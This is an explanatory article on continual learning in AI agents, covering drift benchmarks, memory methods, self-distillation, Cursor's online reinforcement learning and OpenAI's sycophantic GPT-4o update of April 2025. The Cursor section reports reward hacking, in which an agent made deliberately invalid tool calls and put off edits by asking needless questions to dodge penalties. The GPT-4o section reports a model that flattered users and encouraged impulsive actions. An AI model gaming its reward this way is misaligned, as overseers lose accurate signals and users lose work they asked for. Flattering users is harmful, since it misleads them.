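| Workflow drift | Requests that lack a necessary detail, then complete requests, both for the same software tools |
| Domain drift | Simulated science experiments, complete software requests, motor racing database |
| Compound drift | Programming database, motor racing database, incomplete requests, complete requests |

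The researchers compared three methods. ReasoningBank writes a note after each task and, before a new task, retrieves the one note whose original request is most similar to the new one. GEPA rewrites a section of the system prompt, which the agent reads for every task. Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the controlling code.

At the end of each block, the researchers tested the agent on held-out tasks from every group in the stream. They define a group's plasticity as its accuracy at the end of its own block minus its starting accuracy, measured before any learning. Interference is the average amount by which the group's accuracy falls below its starting accuracy before its block begins. Forgetting is the drop in accuracy from the end of its block to the end of the stream. Stability is the negative of the sum of interference and forgetting, so the best possible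 score is zero.

For example, while GEPA was learning about databases in the compound stream, its accuracy on incomplete requests averaged 6.1 points below the starting level. That accuracy was 14.0 points above the starting level after the block on incomplete requests and 12.0 above at the end, a drop of 2.0. Plasticity was therefore 14.0 and stability was −(6.1 + 2.0) = −8.1. Stability here concerns accuracy on tasks other than the one being learned, not the number of answers that change.

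Each cell in the table gives plasticity, then stability, in percentage points.

| Stream | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic drift | 0.7 / −1.1 | 1.7 / −4.8 | −2.0 / −0.3 |
| Workflow drift | 8.5 / −4.8 | 11.0 / −6.5 | 3.8 / −0.5 |
| Domain drift | 1.1 / −0.4 | 4.7 / −2.4 | 4.2 / −3.1 |
| Compound drift | 3.1 / −1.4 | 7.5 / −3.3 | 2.9 / −4.4 |
| Average | 3.3 / −1.9 | 6.2 / −4.3 | 2.2 / −2.1 |
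| Average gain at the end of the stream | 2.5 | 3.7 | 1.4 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the methods trade stability for plasticity. The stability and plasticity scores have a correlation of about −0.7 across the 12 combinations of method and stream. Part of this correlation is arithmetic, because an agent that gains 15 points on a group has 15 more points to lose. The gain at the end of the stream avoids this problem, and GEPA had the largest such gain despite having the worst stability.

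Chance also lowers the stability score, because the score counts drops in accuracy and ignores rises. Most of the accuracy figures come from 400 attempts each, so chance alone would produce an average drop of up to about 1.4 points between two of them, with rises counted as zero. ReasoningBank's small losses under topic and domain drift may therefore be due to chance.

### How a rule for one task harms another

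If a user asks an agent to book a flight but leaves out the date, the agent should ask for it. In the compound stream, GEPA learned from two blocks of database questions before it learned from any incomplete requests like this one. By then its prompt contained instructions to explore the data and test every query before submitting an answer. An agent with these instructions tends to call lookup tools instead of asking the user. At that point, accuracy on incomplete requests was 6.8 points below its starting level.

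GEPA also forgot what it had learned about the databases. When the software requests began, it condensed seven sections of database advice, 3,386 characters in total, into one section of 1,034 characters. Its four-point gain on the motor racing database had disappeared by the end of the stream. In the domain stream, by contrast, it kept all its advice on science experiments word for word, added new sections, and forgot nothing. The method does not ensure that GEPA will add sections instead of condensing existing ones.

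When Chen and colleagues presented the compound stream's four groups in random order, GEPA's final gain fell from 5.8 points to 0.9, because rules for all four groups still had to share the space in one prompt. By contrast, McCloskey and Cohen's network could learn all its sums when they came in random order.

The largest losses came when similar requests needed opposite responses. The starting agent asked for missing details in fewer than 6% of its attempts at incomplete requests. After GEPA updated the agent on a block of these requests in the workflow stream, the agent asked in 29.8% of attempts, and accuracy was 15.5 points above the start. The next block penalised unnecessary questions, so GEPA replaced its rule with one to act at once. The agent then asked in only 11.2% of attempts at incomplete requests, and accuracy on them lost 13 of the 15.5 points it had gained. The right response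 to an incomplete request had not changed, so a rule to ask only when a detail is missing would have suited both blocks.

ReasoningBank avoids overwriting by storing each note separately, but it can retrieve the wrong one. It has no equivalent of the vigilance test in adaptive resonance theory, which rejects poor matches, so it always supplies the nearest note. As a result, until a group's own block of tasks began, every note the agent retrieved for that group came from another kind of task. Requiring a minimum similarity could exclude many of these notes.

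Chen and colleagues describe "retrieval collision", in which an agent retrieves a note from a past request that resembles the current one but needs a different response. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, an incomplete request scores 0.837 on average with the nearest other incomplete request and 0.840 with the nearest complete one, so the score does not show whether the old response suits the new request. By the end of the workflow stream, the agent retrieved a note from a complete request, with advice to go ahead, in 52% of its attempts at incomplete ones. Accuracy on incomplete requests fell by eight points.

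### What a validation gate blocks, and what it misses

Meta-Harness's validation gate accepts an edit only if it raises accuracy on tasks from the current part of the stream. Under topic and workflow drift, the gate rejected at least half of the proposed edits. When Chen and colleagues removed it, stability fell from −0.3 to −3.1 under topic drift and from −0.5 to −5.5 under workflow drift.

They attribute Meta-Harness's low plasticity on these streams to its gate, which approved edits that raised accuracy on a few validation tasks but lowered it on held-out tasks of the same kind. However, they give no plasticity figure for the version without the gate. The nearest comparison is GEPA, which has no such gate and scored 1.7 and 11.0, against −2.0 and 3.8 for Meta-Harness. The two methods differ in other ways, so the gate may account for only part of the gap. An agent that never changed would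 score zero on both measures, so Meta-Harness did worse under topic drift than no learning.

The gate also cannot detect harm to tasks outside the current block. In the compound stream, Meta-Harness added a rule against acting on incomplete requests to its prompt, memory and skill files. Halfway through the next block, the gate accepted an edit that replaced the rule in all three with instructions to act at once. The share of attempts at incomplete requests in which the agent asked for missing details fell from 60.8% to 8.5%, and accuracy on those requests fell by 10.2 points. Adding some tasks from earlier blocks to the validation set could have exposed this loss, but not harm to kinds of task the agent had not yet seen.

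In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) describe a code-repair agent that tests each proposed skill by running it and stores the accepted skills by task family. With the same proposed and accepted skills, retrieving only from the matching family raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. Over 27 streams in random order, the method beat one shared memory by 0.063 and an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no learning. The method depends on knowing which family a task belongs to, and the agents in the four drifting streams did not have that information.

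### Measuring whether experience helps

An agent can do well on a series of tasks because its model is good, without learning anything along the way. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice on the same tasks, once with its accumulated experience and once starting afresh each time. Their measure is

normalised gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

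An agent that scores 0.2 without experience and 0.4 with it, out of a maximum of 1, has achieved 25% of the possible gain. In one of the six kinds of task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names, using as few queries as possible. Halfway through, the table names and data formats change, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

| System | Model | Normalised gain | Cost of a run |
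|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves ten related notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Keeps its full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $32 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |

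Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than using systems built to manage memory. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0 improved results as much as keeping the full history did. The streams were only tens of tasks long, and an agent that works for months may produce more history than its model can read.

They also report that agents often stuck to early, mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong. This lag can arise even with frozen weights because the agent keeps rereading its old conclusions. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Asawa and colleagues define stability as the gain on the first task after a change, and plasticity as the gain on later tasks before the next change. By these measures, the notepad with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information, while full history and Claude Code were the most plastic.

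*Continual Learning Exam*, published in October 2026, tests newer models on 120 professional tasks of five levels each, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels, even though it could revise a failed submission once after feedback. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 33.2%. These percentages reflect both ability and learning, because a strong model may pass a level without using anything from earlier ones.

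The order of the tasks affects what such tests can show. In *AGENTCL*, Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues built streams designed so that later tasks reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. These streams separated good memory designs from poor ones more clearly than streams without planned reuse, where memory produced small gains and sometimes losses. *ContinualSkillBench* found that the benefit of working through tasks in sequence varies greatly between models and domains.

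### Changing the weights without losing old skills

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce an expert's answers word for word. Those answers may be phrased very differently from the model's own, so training can change the model much more than the new skill requires. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) instead use one copy of the model to teach another. The teacher receives the question, an expert's answer and an instruction to write its own response. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. At each step of that answer, training moves the student's probabilities for the next word towards the teacher's.

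On a test of choosing the right software tool, the model solved 42% of the examples alone and all of them when shown the expert's answer. With the answer, its reasoning was valid in all 50 cases that the researchers inspected. The teacher's predictions also stayed closer to the original model's, at a distance of 0.68 on a standard measure, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary fine-tuning.

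When the researchers used the new method to train one model on three skills in turn, the model kept each skill while it learned the next. With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on each skill fell once training on the next began. The new method was also the only one tested that improved performance on a new task without a significant loss on general benchmarks. The researchers measured retention but did not report how many individual answers changed.

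They also taught a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training, and compared it with a frozen model that always received the right article to read.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
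| Frozen model given the right article | 91% | 100% |

The frozen model did best here because it always had the right article. A real search could return the wrong article, as ReasoningBank did with similar requests.

Self-distillation takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. A small model with three billion parameters learned less from it than from ordinary fine-tuning, because the model was not good enough at using the expert's answer. The method also works poorly when the model must completely change its style of answering, such as by starting to write out its reasoning. Like distillation from an old version of a classifier, it limits how much the model can change. Other work on agents addresses the same problem. *Agent-Dice* (2026) merges weight updates to strengthen the knowledge they share, while *CGL* deals with agents that must keep learning as the apps they operate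 change.

### Training on live user feedback

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on the reactions of its users. It began with Tab, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, showing a suggestion earns on average

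0.75p − 0.25(1−p) = p − 0.25

so training favours a suggestion only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer.

This kind of training needs users' reactions to the version being updated, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can compute the next update. This took 1.5 to 2 hours for Tab, and it means that users see frequent changes. If Cursor kept serving an old snapshot while training a copy, it would collect reactions to the wrong model.

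Cursor extended the method to Composer, its coding agent, and described the result in March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can reach users every five hours. Before each release, the company tests the candidate for significant regressions. In a comparison on live users, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response time fell by 10.3%. These are the company's own figures, and they do not show how much the agent's behaviour varied between versions.

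The agent also learned to exploit gaps in the feedback. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent made an invalid tool call, so these calls went unpenalized. If success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the agent succeeds at a certain kind of task 30% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid call. The agent therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as failures.

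In another case, the agent learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor noticed through product monitoring that the share of responses with edits was falling, and changed the reward. Without the change, the share would have fallen steeply. As with bio-creep in medical software, comparing each version only with the previous one can easily miss such a trend.

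Some qualities are also hard to test before release. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* notes that existing benchmarks are not very good at capturing a model's communication style or how much effort it puts into a task.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

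OpenAI first explained the sycophancy of its GPT‑4o update in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

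OpenAI's update passed most of its checks. The model generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, including those about its behaviour, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk that the model would flatter users for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

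The only warnings came from expert testers who spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, though none explicitly mentioned flattery. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because it evaluated the model partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped to train it. If people tend to rate agreeable answers highly, the training and the test are biased in the same direction, and adding users reduces the uncertainty but not the bias. An adaptive filter has the same weakness when its observations are all biased in one direction.

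Measuring how often a particular behaviour occurs is more useful than counting changed answers, because two versions of a chatbot word almost every reply differently. For example, testers could ask both versions questions in which the user states a false belief, then compare how often each one agrees with it. Chen and colleagues' rate of clarifying questions and Cursor's share of responses with edits are measures of this kind.

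OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for flattery and treat behavioural issues, such as deception, unreliability and personality problems, as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI used both ways of adapting a language model to withdraw the update. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. The next day it began restoring the earlier weights, which took about 24 hours because it had to keep the service stable. OpenAI expects its tests to keep missing subtle changes in tone or style that people notice only in everyday use, so it will sometimes have to undo an update after release.
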